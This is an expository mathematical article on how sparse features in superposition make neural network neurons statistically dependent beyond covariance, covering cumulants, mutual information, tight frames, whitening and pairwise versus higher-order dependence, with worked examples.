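# Superposition of sparse features and higher-order dependence among neurons

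## What are neurons, features and higher-order dependence?

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, its activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, in the basis the network uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by studying their internals, would like each neuron to stand for one recognisable property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a court case in a text. This is rare in large language models, where most neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties.

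One explanation is that the network's real variables are features rather than neurons. A feature is a variable that the network is assumed to represent with its own direction in activation space, such as whether a text is in French. If there are more features than neurons, the directions have to overlap, and each neuron carries a mix of features. Two neurons that share features are then statistically dependent, even if the features are independent of one another, and this dependence need not appear in the neurons' covariance.

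### The linear mixing model

Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons and represents $m$ features. Let $s$ be the list of feature values on some input, and let $W$ be a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where each column is the direction of one feature. The linear mixing model is

$$x = Ws, \qquad x_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, s_j .$$

A small case has two neurons and three features, with directions of length one set 120° apart:

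$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If feature 1 alone is active with value 2, the neurons' values are (2, 0). Feature 2 alone at value 2 gives (−1, 1.73), and the two together give the sum, (1, 1.73). Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so it is hard to tell from its value alone which one was active.

A feature is sparse if it is zero on most inputs; $p$ is the probability that it is active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of the current understanding of superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature for him would almost always be zero. They also argue for the linear form, partly because the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it lies along a direction. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues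 (2025) tested additivity directly in an image network. The activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball added up to roughly the vector for a picture of both. Ten further examples agreed, though that is a small sample, and raw pixels showed no such effect.

The model suits some layers better than others. A sum of directions naturally describes the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, because the residual stream is a running vector to which each block adds its output. The model fits neurons after a nonlinearity less well. For example, the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one feature alone drives a neuron's input to 1 and another alone drives it to −1. The neuron outputs 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, which sum to 1, but when both features are present their inputs cancel and the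 neuron outputs 0.

One drawback of preferring the residual stream is that "neuron" becomes a looser term. In theory, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights around it to match would give the same network, so the stream's coordinates should be arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that they are not arbitrary in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

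### Rotation is not superposition

A neuron can respond to several features for two quite different reasons. Start with two features lying along the axes of two neurons, and turn both directions by 45°:

$$x_1 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, but no information is lost, because adding and subtracting the neurons' activations and dividing by $\sqrt 2$ recovers the features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that polysemantic neurons can result from the coordinate system alone. Much the same holds for skewed axes, as long as $W$ is square and invertible. In signal processing, this is called the cocktail party problem, which Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2012) describe in *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* as $n$ people talking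 in a room with $n$ microphones, each of which records a blend of the voices.

Superposition is linear mixing with more features than neurons. $W$ then has no inverse, and different feature values can produce the same activation vector. In the example above, features 1 and 2 together gave (1, 1.73), and feature 3 alone, at value −2, gives the same vector. Forbidding negative values removes that collision but not all others, because all three features at equal strength cancel to (0, 0), the same vector as when no feature is active. Telling such cases apart requires knowing which feature values are likely. Sparsity provides some of that knowledge, because it makes one active feature more likely than two.

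Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. Their synthetic features were zero with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A small network compressed them with a matrix $W$, then rebuilt them with the transpose of $W$, a bias and a ReLU, and training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two neurons, the outcome depended on sparsity:

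- When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest.
- When they were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs.
- At 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon.

The same network without the final ReLU never did this.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity helps. A single neuron encodes two independent on/off features, each active with probability $p$, as $x = s_1 - s_2$. A positive value is read as feature 1 and a negative value as feature 2. This rule fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.05$ it explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains half, however sparse the features are.

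In higher dimensions the overlaps (inner products) can be small. For $m$ unit-length feature directions in $n$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $m(m-n)/n$ on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct features. With 1,024 features in 512 neurons, this bound corresponds to a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.03 per pair, but each feature is paired with 1,023 others.

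Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. Their basic experiments treat features as independent, which simplifies the mathematics but is probably false of language. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same sort of network on the presence or absence of 10,000 words in Wikipedia text. The representations of the months of the year formed a circle that matched their pattern of co-occurrence, and the overlap between related words helped the network reconstruct its input.

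### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get the features back from activations alone. It is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than $x$, which has to rebuild $x$ from a few active entries. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, mainly on the residual streams of two small language models, the hidden layer is $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, the reconstruction is $\hat x = M^{\top} c$, and the loss is

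$$\mathcal L(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is the sum of the entries of $c$, which are all nonnegative, and it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Each row of $M$ is a learned direction with its length fixed at one, which prevents the network from lowering the penalty by growing the directions and shrinking $c$. Many SAEs use separate matrices for encoding and decoding, as in *LangFIR* (2026), and the Top-K variant replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest entries. Each entry of $c$ is called an SAE latent and is a candidate for a feature, though researchers disagree about how good a candidate it is.

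### Measuring dependence

Two variables are independent if each of their joint probabilities is the product of the separate ones, $P(x,y) = P(x)P(y)$, as with two separate coin tosses. Their covariance is $E[xy] - E[x]E[y]$, where $E$ is the average. If $x$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and $y$ is a copy of $x$, their covariance is 1. Independent variables have zero covariance, but variables with zero covariance can still be dependent. For example, if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $y = x^2$, the covariance is zero even though $x$ completely determines $y$.

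Mutual information catches this. It is

$$I(x;y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

and it is zero only under independence. Two copies of one fair coin share one bit. For three or more variables the same idea gives the total departure from independence: add up the entropies of the variables taken singly (entropy is uncertainty in bits) and subtract the entropy of the whole set. Schneidman, Still and colleagues, in *Network information and connected correlations*, use the name multi-information for this total.

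Cumulants are statistics built from moments, the averages of powers. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the fourth, for a variable with mean zero, is

$$\kappa_4(x) = E[x^4] - 3\,E[x^2]^2 .$$

Cumulants suit linear mixing because of three properties that Belkin and colleagues list. The cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants. Multiplying a variable by $a$ multiplies its $r$-th cumulant by $a^r$. All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second are zero. For example, a fair ±1 coin has $\kappa_4 = 1 - 3 = -2$, so the sum of two independent coins has $\kappa_4 = -4$.

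Covariance is the second-order joint cumulant. Variables are independent exactly when every joint cumulant that mixes different variables is zero, at every order. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) starts from this result. Zero covariance satisfies only the second-order condition.

Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. It is zero for a Gaussian, −2 for the coin and −1 for the sum of two coins. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* tracks excess kurtosis through training as a measure of how special the residual stream's own coordinates are.

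For a sparse feature it is large. Take a signed feature that is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise $+a$ or $-a$ with equal chance. Its mean is zero and its variance is $pa^2$, so unit variance requires $a = 1/\sqrt p$. The fourth moment is then $pa^4 = 1/p$, and

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p} - 3 .$$

A signed feature whose active values have a fixed size has an excess kurtosis of 97 if it is active on one input in a hundred, and 7 if it is active on one in ten. At an activation probability of $p = 1/3$ the excess kurtosis is zero, although the feature is not Gaussian, so a zero fourth cumulant is not enough to show that a feature is Gaussian. Excess kurtosis is higher if the active values vary in size, and with Gaussian active values it is $3/p - 3$. The sign makes little difference at $p = 0.01$, where an on/off feature has an excess kurtosis of about 95. However, an on/off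 feature is asymmetric, so it also has a third cumulant. The signed feature's third cumulant is zero by symmetry, so the fourth is the first that can show it is not Gaussian.

### Two meanings of "higher-order"

"Higher-order dependence" can mean any dependence that remains when all covariances are zero. Even two neurons can have it. Martin, Hlinka and Davidsen (2016), in *Pairwise Network Information and Nonlinear Correlations*, give an example with any number of variables, each equally often −1, 0 or 1. A third of the time, all of them are 0. The rest of the time, their signs are independent coin tosses. Every covariance is zero, but any two variables have 0.92 bits of mutual information because they are always 0 at the same time.

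Higher-order dependence can also mean dependence among three or more units that is not determined by the joint distributions of all pairs. The standard example, which Schneidman and colleagues use, is exclusive-or. Two independent units are each on half the time, and a third is on when exactly one of the first two is on. Any two of the three are independent, but the three together have two bits of entropy instead of the three they would have if all were independent. Studying only pairs would not reveal this dependence. To measure such dependence in general, Schneidman and colleagues compare the real distribution with the least structured one that has the same pair distributions (a pairwise maximum-entropy model).

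A rule can involve three units without producing higher-order dependence. If the third unit is on exactly when the other two are both on, we can already tell from the pairs that it is never on when either of the others is off, and that it is on as often as both of them are on together. Only one joint distribution fits these facts. The table gives the amounts for three units in each case.

| Three units | Covariances | Total dependence (bits) | Part that pairs fix | Part beyond pairs |
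|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent together, random signs | all zero | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0 |
| Third = first AND second | some nonzero | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Third = first XOR second | all zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dependence beyond pairs is a narrower notion than dependence beyond covariances. A pair's joint distribution determines its covariance, so covariances can't explain any dependence that the pairwise distributions leave unexplained. The first row shows that the converse is false. A test that uses only covariances will therefore label some structure "not pairwise" even though the pairwise distributions explain it fully. Martin and colleagues found this in simulations of three weakly coupled oscillators, with each oscillator's phase divided into more than two levels. Correlations captured almost none of the total dependence, while the mutual informations between pairs captured over 80% of it.

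If two on/off units have zero covariance, they are independent, because their activation rates and covariance determine their whole joint distribution. So a pair of neurons or latents can show dependence beyond covariance in their graded values but lose it when we record only whether each is active.

The order of a cumulant does not determine which meaning of "higher-order dependence" applies. $\mathrm{Cum}(x_1, x_1, x_2, x_2)$ is a fourth-order cumulant but involves only two neurons. In the AND example, the three units have a nonzero third-order cumulant, 1/16, even though their pairwise distributions determine the full joint distribution.

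This distinction raises two questions about superposition. First, if sparse features are independent, does mixing them through $x = Ws$ make the neurons dependent beyond covariance, beyond pairs, or both? Second, does switching from neurons to SAE latents remove that dependence, or does some of it remain because the features were never independent?

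## How can independent features make uncorrelated neurons dependent?

The covariance of two neurons is a sum with one term per feature. A term is positive if the feature moves both neurons in the same direction and negative if it moves them in opposite directions, so the total can be zero even if the neurons share every feature. Fourth-order statistics are also sums over features, but some of them contain the weights only as squares. When the features are sparse, all the terms in such a sum are positive, so they can't cancel, and the neurons are dependent even if their covariance is zero.

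### Cumulants add up over features

Assume that the features are independent and that $x = Ws$ holds exactly. Take any list of numbers $u$, one per neuron, and write $w_a$ for column $a$ of $W$, the direction of feature $a$. Then $u \cdot x = \sum_a (u \cdot w_a)\, s_a$, which is a sum of independent variables. The average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages, so taking logarithms gives

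$$\log E\!\left[e^{u \cdot x}\right] = \sum_a \log E\!\left[e^{(u \cdot w_a)\, s_a}\right].$$

The joint cumulants of the neurons are the derivatives of the left side at $u = 0$. On the right side, each derivative with respect to $u_i$ brings out a factor $W_{ia}$ from the term for feature $a$. Four derivatives give the cumulant sum rule at fourth order:

$$\kappa_{ijkl}(x) = \sum_a W_{ia} W_{ja} W_{ka} W_{la}\; \kappa_4(s_a).$$

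The same pattern holds at every order $d$, where each feature contributes the product of $d$ weights and its $d$-th cumulant. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) uses this rule for any number of features, including more features than neurons. The derivation does not require $W$ to be invertible.

For neurons with mean zero, the left side is a fourth moment minus three products of covariances:

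$$\kappa_{ijkl}(x) = E[x_i x_j x_k x_l] - E[x_i x_j]E[x_k x_l] - E[x_i x_k]E[x_j x_l] - E[x_i x_l]E[x_j x_k].$$

*Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) gives the fourth-order rule for a model with Gaussian noise added to $Ws$. The noise can change the covariances but not the fourth cumulants.

Covariance is the second-order case:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \sum_a W_{ia} W_{ja}\, \mathrm{Var}(s_a).$$

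The variances are positive, but the products of weights can have either sign, so this sum can cancel. Compare the fourth-order entry in which each of two neurons appears twice:

$$\kappa_{iijj}(x) = \sum_a W_{ia}^2\, W_{ja}^2\; \kappa_4(s_a).$$

If every feature has a positive fourth cumulant, $\kappa_{iijj}$ is positive whenever the two neurons share at least one feature. A signed feature with active values of fixed size has a positive fourth cumulant if it is active on less than a third of inputs. For an on/off feature, the threshold is about 21% of inputs. When the two neurons have zero mean and zero covariance, $\kappa_{iijj}$ is the covariance of their squares, so a positive value means that large values of one neuron, of either sign, tend to occur with large values of the other.

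Two neurons that share even one non-Gaussian feature are dependent, even if that feature's fourth cumulant is zero. This follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Wang and Seigal cite. Under the theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then any variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

Two neurons that share no feature are independent, and this can happen even in superposition. For example, Elhage and colleagues' small network learned two opposite pairs of features. If each pair lies along a different neuron's axis, the neurons are $x_1 = s_1 - s_2$ and $x_2 = s_3 - s_4$, which are polysemantic but independent. Most rotations of this arrangement make the neurons share features and so become dependent. The network's output depends on $W$ only through $W^{\top}W$, which a rotation does not change, so rotating the arrangement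 away from the axes does not change the loss.

### Two features rotated by 45°

Take again the pair of features rotated by 45°, with $x_1 = (s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2 = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt2$. Both features are signed and have unit variance, and each is active with probability $p = 0.1$. An active feature therefore equals $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$, and each feature's fourth cumulant is 7.

When one feature is active, both neurons have magnitude 2.24. When both are active, they reinforce each other in one neuron and cancel in the other, which gives magnitudes of 4.47 and 0. The joint probabilities are:

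| | $x_2=-4.47$ | $x_2=-2.24$ | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=2.24$ | $x_2=4.47$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=-4.47$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| $x_1=-2.24$ | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.09 |
| $x_1=0$ | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.815 |
| $x_1=2.24$ | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.09 |
| $x_1=4.47$ | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.815 | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 1 |

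Feature 1 contributes $+1/2$ to the covariance and feature 2 contributes $-1/2$, so the covariance is zero. In the table, the product $x_1 x_2$ is $+5$ in two of the four cells with probability 0.045 and $-5$ in the other two. Squaring removes the signs, so $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is 25 in all four cells. It is zero everywhere else, so its mean is $0.18 \times 25 = 4.5$. If the neurons were independent with unit variance, the mean would be 1. The difference of 3.5 matches the sum rule, which gives $2 \times \tfrac14 \times 7$.

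Each neuron has an entropy of 0.909 bits. The pair has the same entropy as the two features together, 1.138 bits, because the rotation can be undone. The mutual information between the neurons is therefore $2 \times 0.909 - 1.138 = 0.68$ bits.

Most of this dependence is fairly simple, because the two neurons are almost always both zero or both nonzero. If we record only whether each neuron is zero, the two on/off variables have a correlation of 0.97, and their mutual information is still 0.61 bits. The neurons' actual values are uncorrelated only because they have the same sign as often as they have opposite signs.

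Features that are not sparse can have the opposite effect. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) illustrates uncorrelated but dependent variables with four equally likely points, $(-1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. Up to scale, these are the outcomes of two independent fair $\pm1$ coin flips, rotated by 45°. Each coin has a fourth cumulant of $-2$, so $\kappa_{1122}$ is negative. Exactly one of the two variables is nonzero at a time, and their mutual information is one bit.

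### Three features in two neurons

For an example with superposition, take the earlier case of three features with directions 120° apart:

$$x_1 = s_1 - 0.5\,s_2 - 0.5\,s_3, \qquad x_2 = 0.87\,(s_2 - s_3).$$

Let each feature be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of 0.09. Multiplying out the weights gives $WW^{\top} = 1.5\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the neurons' covariance matrix is $0.135\,I$. Both neurons have the same variance and their covariance is zero. The joint probabilities are:

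| | $x_2=-0.87$ | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=0.87$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=-1$ | 0 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.009 |
| $x_1=-0.5$ | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.162 |
| $x_1=0$ | 0 | 0.730 | 0 | 0.730 |
| $x_1=0.5$ | 0.009 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| $x_1=1$ | 0 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 1 |

On/off features are asymmetric, so the dependence already appears at third order. Each feature's third cumulant is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.072$, and the sum rule gives

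$$\kappa_{122} = \sum_a W_{1a} W_{2a}^2\, \kappa_3(s_a) = (-0.375 - 0.375) \times 0.072 = -0.054.$$

Dividing by $0.135^{3/2}$, to give both neurons unit variance, yields about $-1.09$. The value is negative because, as the table shows, feature 2 or feature 3 is active when $x_2$ is far from zero, and each of these pushes $x_1$ down.

The value of $x_1$ also determines whether $x_2$ is zero, but gives no information about the sign of a nonzero $x_2$. The mutual information is therefore the entropy of an event with probability 0.18, which is again 0.68 bits. The agreement with the rotated pair is a coincidence, and the two values differ in the fifth decimal place.

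If five such features form a regular pentagon, as in Elhage and colleagues' network, the greater symmetry makes all the neurons' third cumulants cancel along with the covariance. The dependence then first appears in the fourth-order cumulants. With $p = 0.1$ and both neurons scaled to unit variance, $\kappa_{1122}$ is 0.51 for the pentagon and 0.85 for the triangle. The effect is weaker when each neuron mixes more features, particularly when many are active at once.

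### When covariance shows nothing

The triangle and the pentagon are both tight frames, which are sets of directions satisfying $WW^{\top} = \lambda I$ for some number $\lambda$. If all features have the same variance $v$, the neurons' covariance matrix is $v\,WW^{\top}$, which for a tight frame equals $v\lambda I$. All neurons then have the same variance, and no two of them are correlated. Rotating the axes doesn't change this matrix, so the features' directions cannot be recovered from it. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (2011) gives the three directions at 120° as a well-known example, with $\lambda = 3/2$, and calls them the Mercedes-Benz frame.

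In an equal-norm tight frame, all directions also have the same length. If that length is one, comparing the sums of the diagonal entries on both sides gives $\lambda = m/n$ for $m$ features in $n$ neurons. Ambrus (2014), in *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames*, notes that such frames exist for every $m \ge n$, so there is no upper limit on the number of features that can be stored without correlating the neurons.

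Tight frames also have the least overlap between features. Ambrus gives a new proof of a theorem by Benedetto and Fickus that, among sets of $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions with $m \ge n$, exactly the tight frames minimise the sum of squared overlaps, and every local minimum is a global one. Summed over pairs of distinct features, the minimum is $m(m-n)/n$, the bound that Shi and colleagues use. A network that tries only to reduce the total squared overlap between equally long features would therefore move towards an arrangement in which the neurons are uncorrelated.

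There is some evidence that small networks do this approximately. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues designed, with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 hidden neurons. For each feature, they computed the share of a dimension it has to itself, which is 1 if it overlaps with no other feature. Across the runs, each network's shares added up to nearly its number of neurons. They prove that if the sum exactly equals the number of neurons, the features split into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each group is a tight frame within its subspace.

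That is weaker than one tight frame for the whole layer, because the groups can have different values of $\lambda$. One of their illustrations has a triangle of features in a plane, with $\lambda = 1.5$, and an opposite pair on a third axis, with $\lambda = 2$. If the neurons line up with these subspaces, the covariance matrix is diagonal. If two neurons instead lie at 45° between the plane and the third axis, and the features have unit variance, the neurons each have a variance of 1.75 and their covariance is 0.25, so their correlation is 1/7. The covariance then shows that the two groups have different scales, but not which directions the features take within the triangle.

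The match to the theorem was also less exact when features were very sparse, and Ivanov and colleagues checked it only in toy models. Real features presumably differ in variance. The exact condition is then that the directions, each multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, form a tight frame. A large network probably doesn't satisfy this exactly, so its neurons will usually have some correlations in addition to the higher-order dependence.

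### How mixing turns non-Gaussianity into dependence

Cumulants describe the dependence one order at a time. A decomposition of mutual information describes all of it at once, and applies to any neurons, whether or not they come from independent features. It uses negentropy, written $J$, which is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance minus the entropy of the variable itself. Negentropy is zero only for a Gaussian. Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, split mutual information into a part for correlation and a part for non-Gaussianity. Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, writes the full identity in a form equivalent to

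$$I(x) = C(x) + J(x) - \sum_i J(x_i).$$

Here $J(x)$ is the joint negentropy of all the neurons and $J(x_i)$ is the negentropy of neuron $i$ alone. The correlation term $C(x)$ is the mutual information that Gaussian neurons with the same covariance matrix would have. For two neurons with correlation $\rho$, it is $-\tfrac12 \log_2(1 - \rho^2)$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits.

We can check the identity by writing out the entropies. Let $h(x)$ be the entropy of the neurons together, $h(x_i)$ the entropy of one neuron, and $g(x)$ and $g(x_i)$ the entropies of the matching Gaussians. Then

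$$C(x) = \sum_i g(x_i) - g(x), \quad J(x) = g(x) - h(x), \quad J(x_i) = g(x_i) - h(x_i).$$

Substituting these into the right side cancels every Gaussian entropy and leaves $\sum_i h(x_i) - h(x)$, which is the mutual information.

Now suppose that there are as many neurons as features, that the features are independent with unit variance, and that $W$ is orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so $C(x) = 0$. An invertible linear map does not change the joint negentropy, because it transforms the best-fitting Gaussian in the same way as the data. So $J(x) = J(s)$. The features are independent, so their joint negentropy is just the sum of their separate ones. This leaves

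$$I(x) = \sum_a J(s_a) - \sum_i J(x_i).$$

Each neuron is a weighted sum of several features, and its distribution is usually closer to Gaussian than theirs. The dependence between the neurons equals the sum of the features' individual negentropies minus the sum of the neurons' individual negentropies.

This does not apply directly to the rotated pair, because Cardoso assumes that every feature has a strictly positive density. A feature that is exactly zero 90% of the time has no density, and its negentropy is infinite. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature gives it a positive density. The noise is small compared with the gaps between the possible values, so the mutual information remains 0.68 bits. Each feature then has a negentropy of 2.76 bits, and each neuron has 2.42 bits. The total is 5.52 bits for the two features and 4.84 bits for the two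 neurons, and the difference of 0.68 bits equals the mutual information.

Mutual information between noiseless discrete units is a poor measure of how strongly a network mixes its features. In the discrete example, if the rotation is 1° rather than 45° and the features take exact values, either neuron's value identifies both features. The mutual information is then 1.14 bits, more than at 45°, although $\kappa_{1122}$ is only about 0.004. With the noise, the mutual information is under 0.05 bits.

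Similarly, the rotation shrinks the individual fourth cumulants and creates a joint one. *CuBICA* (Blaschke and Wiskott, 2004) uses the fact that a rotation preserves the sum of squares of all cumulants of a given order. Before the rotation, only the features' own fourth cumulants are nonzero, and the sum is $7^2 + 7^2 = 98$. Afterwards, each neuron has a fourth cumulant of 3.5, and the joint cumulant $\kappa_{1122}$, which appears in six index orders, is also 3.5. The sum is $8 \times 3.5^2$, again 98, but three quarters of it now comes from entries that involve both neurons.

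### What changes in superposition

With more features than neurons, the map from features to neurons is not invertible, so $J(x)$ no longer equals the features' total negentropy. Cardoso's identity still holds, but negentropy lost in individual neurons no longer has to appear as dependence among them.

Naimark's theorem says that a tight frame with $\lambda = 1$ is a projection of perpendicular unit vectors from a higher-dimensional space. So when neurons carry features in a tight frame, their activations are, up to scale, some of the coordinates of a rotated feature vector, and the other coordinates are missing. For the triangle, the missing coordinate is $(s_1 + s_2 + s_3)/\sqrt3$, which counts how many features are active.

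The three coordinates have a total dependence of 1.65 bits, which equals the negentropy lost in the rotation. Of this, 0.68 bits are dependence between the two neurons. The other 0.97 bits are dependence between the neurons and the missing count, and an observer who sees only the neurons can't measure that part. So superposition can produce a smaller measurable dependence than a rotation of the same features that keeps every coordinate.

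Rotating the axes cannot remove the dependence that remains in the triangle, whereas turning them back by 45° makes the units in the rotated pair independent. When the triangle's units are scaled to unit variance, $\kappa_{1122}$ is 0.85 at every angle.

No invertible linear map can make $n$ neurons independent if their non-Gaussian features lie along more than $n$ lines in activation space. Suppose such a map produced $n$ independent outputs. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, each of these features could then affect only one output. All the features that affect the same output would have to lie along one line, so there could be at most $n$ lines. This argument doesn't rule out independence for the two opposite pairs of features discussed above, because they occupy only two lines in two dimensions.

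### Gaussian features and whitening

Everything above relies on the features not being Gaussian. If they all were, their cumulants above order two would be zero, and by the sum rule so would those of the neurons. The neurons would then be jointly Gaussian, and Hyvärinen points out that such variables are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated. In Cardoso's identity, all the negentropies would be zero, leaving only the correlation term.

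For example, if the two sparse features in the rotated pair are replaced with Gaussians of unit variance, the joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the 45° rotation leaves it unchanged and the neurons are independent. Likewise, any number of Gaussian features in a tight frame would produce independent neurons. A lack of higher-order dependence among neurons is therefore not evidence that a network has no superposition. When Gaussian and sparse features are mixed, both contribute to the covariance, but only the sparse ones contribute at higher orders. This also affects whether the neurons' statistics can identify the directions in $W$.

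Whitening, a standard way to remove correlations, multiplies the neuron vector by a matrix that makes the covariance equal to the identity. This sets Cardoso's correlation term to zero but does not remove the rest of the dependence. Hyvärinen writes that for non-Gaussian data whitening "does not at all imply independence". The rotated pair, for example, is already white and still has 0.68 bits of mutual information. For the triangle, whitening only multiplies both neurons by the same number, which does not change their mutual information.

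*A Short Course on Frame Theory* shows that multiplying the directions in any frame by the inverse square root of $WW^{\top}$ gives a tight frame with $\lambda = 1$. If the features have unit variance, this is the same operation as whitening the neurons. The resulting directions can differ in length, but the whitened neurons are always uncorrelated, so their covariance doesn't reveal any dependence between them.

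Some versions of whitening can even increase the dependence. One common method rotates the data onto its principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, and then rescales each to unit variance. For the two noisy sparse features, let $x_1 = s_1$ and $x_2 = s_2 + 0.01\,s_1$. These neurons have a correlation of about 0.01 and less than 0.01 bits of mutual information. Because their variances are almost equal, this small correlation puts the principal components at almost exactly 45° to the neurons' axes. Whitening removes the correlation but produces nearly the same units as the 45° rotation, which have about 0.68 bits of mutual information.

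## Does mixing create interactions that no pair of neurons shows?

If independent features mix linearly, any dependence among the neurons has to appear in at least one pair. The neurons therefore cannot form an exclusive-or, where every pair is independent but the whole set is not. This result no longer holds if we record each neuron only as on or off. Even when it holds, the pairs may not account for all of the dependence.

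### Graded neurons cannot form an exclusive-or

The result follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, by which two independent weighted sums of independent variables can share only Gaussian ones. Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved it independently in 1953. *The Kagan characterization theorem on Banach spaces* (2022) writes the two sums as

$$L_1 = a_1\xi_1 + \dots + a_n\xi_n, \qquad L_2 = b_1\xi_1 + \dots + b_n\xi_n,$$

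with independent variables $\xi_j$ and all weights nonzero.

The cumulant sum rule gives most of a proof, at least for variables with finite cumulants of every order. If the two sums are independent, all their joint cumulants are zero. So for every order $d$, and every $t$ from 1 to $d-1$,

$$\sum_j a_j^{\,d-t}\, b_j^{\,t}\; \kappa_d(\xi_j) = 0.$$

These are $d-1$ linear equations in the $n$ unknowns $\kappa_d(\xi_j)$. If the ratios $b_j/a_j$ all differ, then for $d > n$ every $\kappa_d(\xi_j)$ must be zero. Each variable therefore has only finitely many nonzero cumulants, so by a theorem of Marcinkiewicz it must be Gaussian or constant.

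Suppose that $x = Ws$, that the features are independent and non-Gaussian, and that every pair of neurons is independent. A feature with a nonzero weight in two neurons would have to be Gaussian, so each feature affects at most one neuron. The neurons then depend on separate sets of independent features, so they are mutually independent. This holds for any number of features, so it covers superposition.

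Pairwise independent neurons are still jointly independent when some of the features are Gaussian. Several neurons can share Gaussian features, but no two share a non-Gaussian one, so all covariance between neurons comes from the Gaussian features. Pairwise independence makes these covariances zero. Because the Gaussian features' contributions to the neurons are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means that these contributions are independent.

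*Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (Comon, 1994) applies the theorem to the case where an orthogonal matrix mixes as many features as there are outputs. If at most one feature is Gaussian and none is constant, pairwise independence of the outputs implies that they are all mutually independent and that each output is a single feature up to its sign. An ICA algorithm that works on whitened data therefore needs to aim only for pairwise independence.

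This argument requires the features to be independent. If three features formed an exclusive-or and each had its own neuron, the neurons would form one too, even without mixing.

### Pairs can still miss part of the dependence

The theorem does not rule out three-way structure in addition to pair dependence. Take three neurons and three on/off features, with each feature shared by two neurons:

$$x_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + s_3, \qquad x_3 = s_1 + s_3.$$

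Let each feature be 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Every pair of neurons shares a feature and has a correlation of 0.5. The three neurons' values add up to twice the number of active features, so their sum is always even. This rule can't be seen from any pair of neurons alone. The table compares the true probabilities with those of the least structured distribution that has the same pair distributions.

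| Values of the three neurons, in any order | True probability | Least structured, same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.729 | 0.673 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.169 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.243 | 0.074 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.057 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
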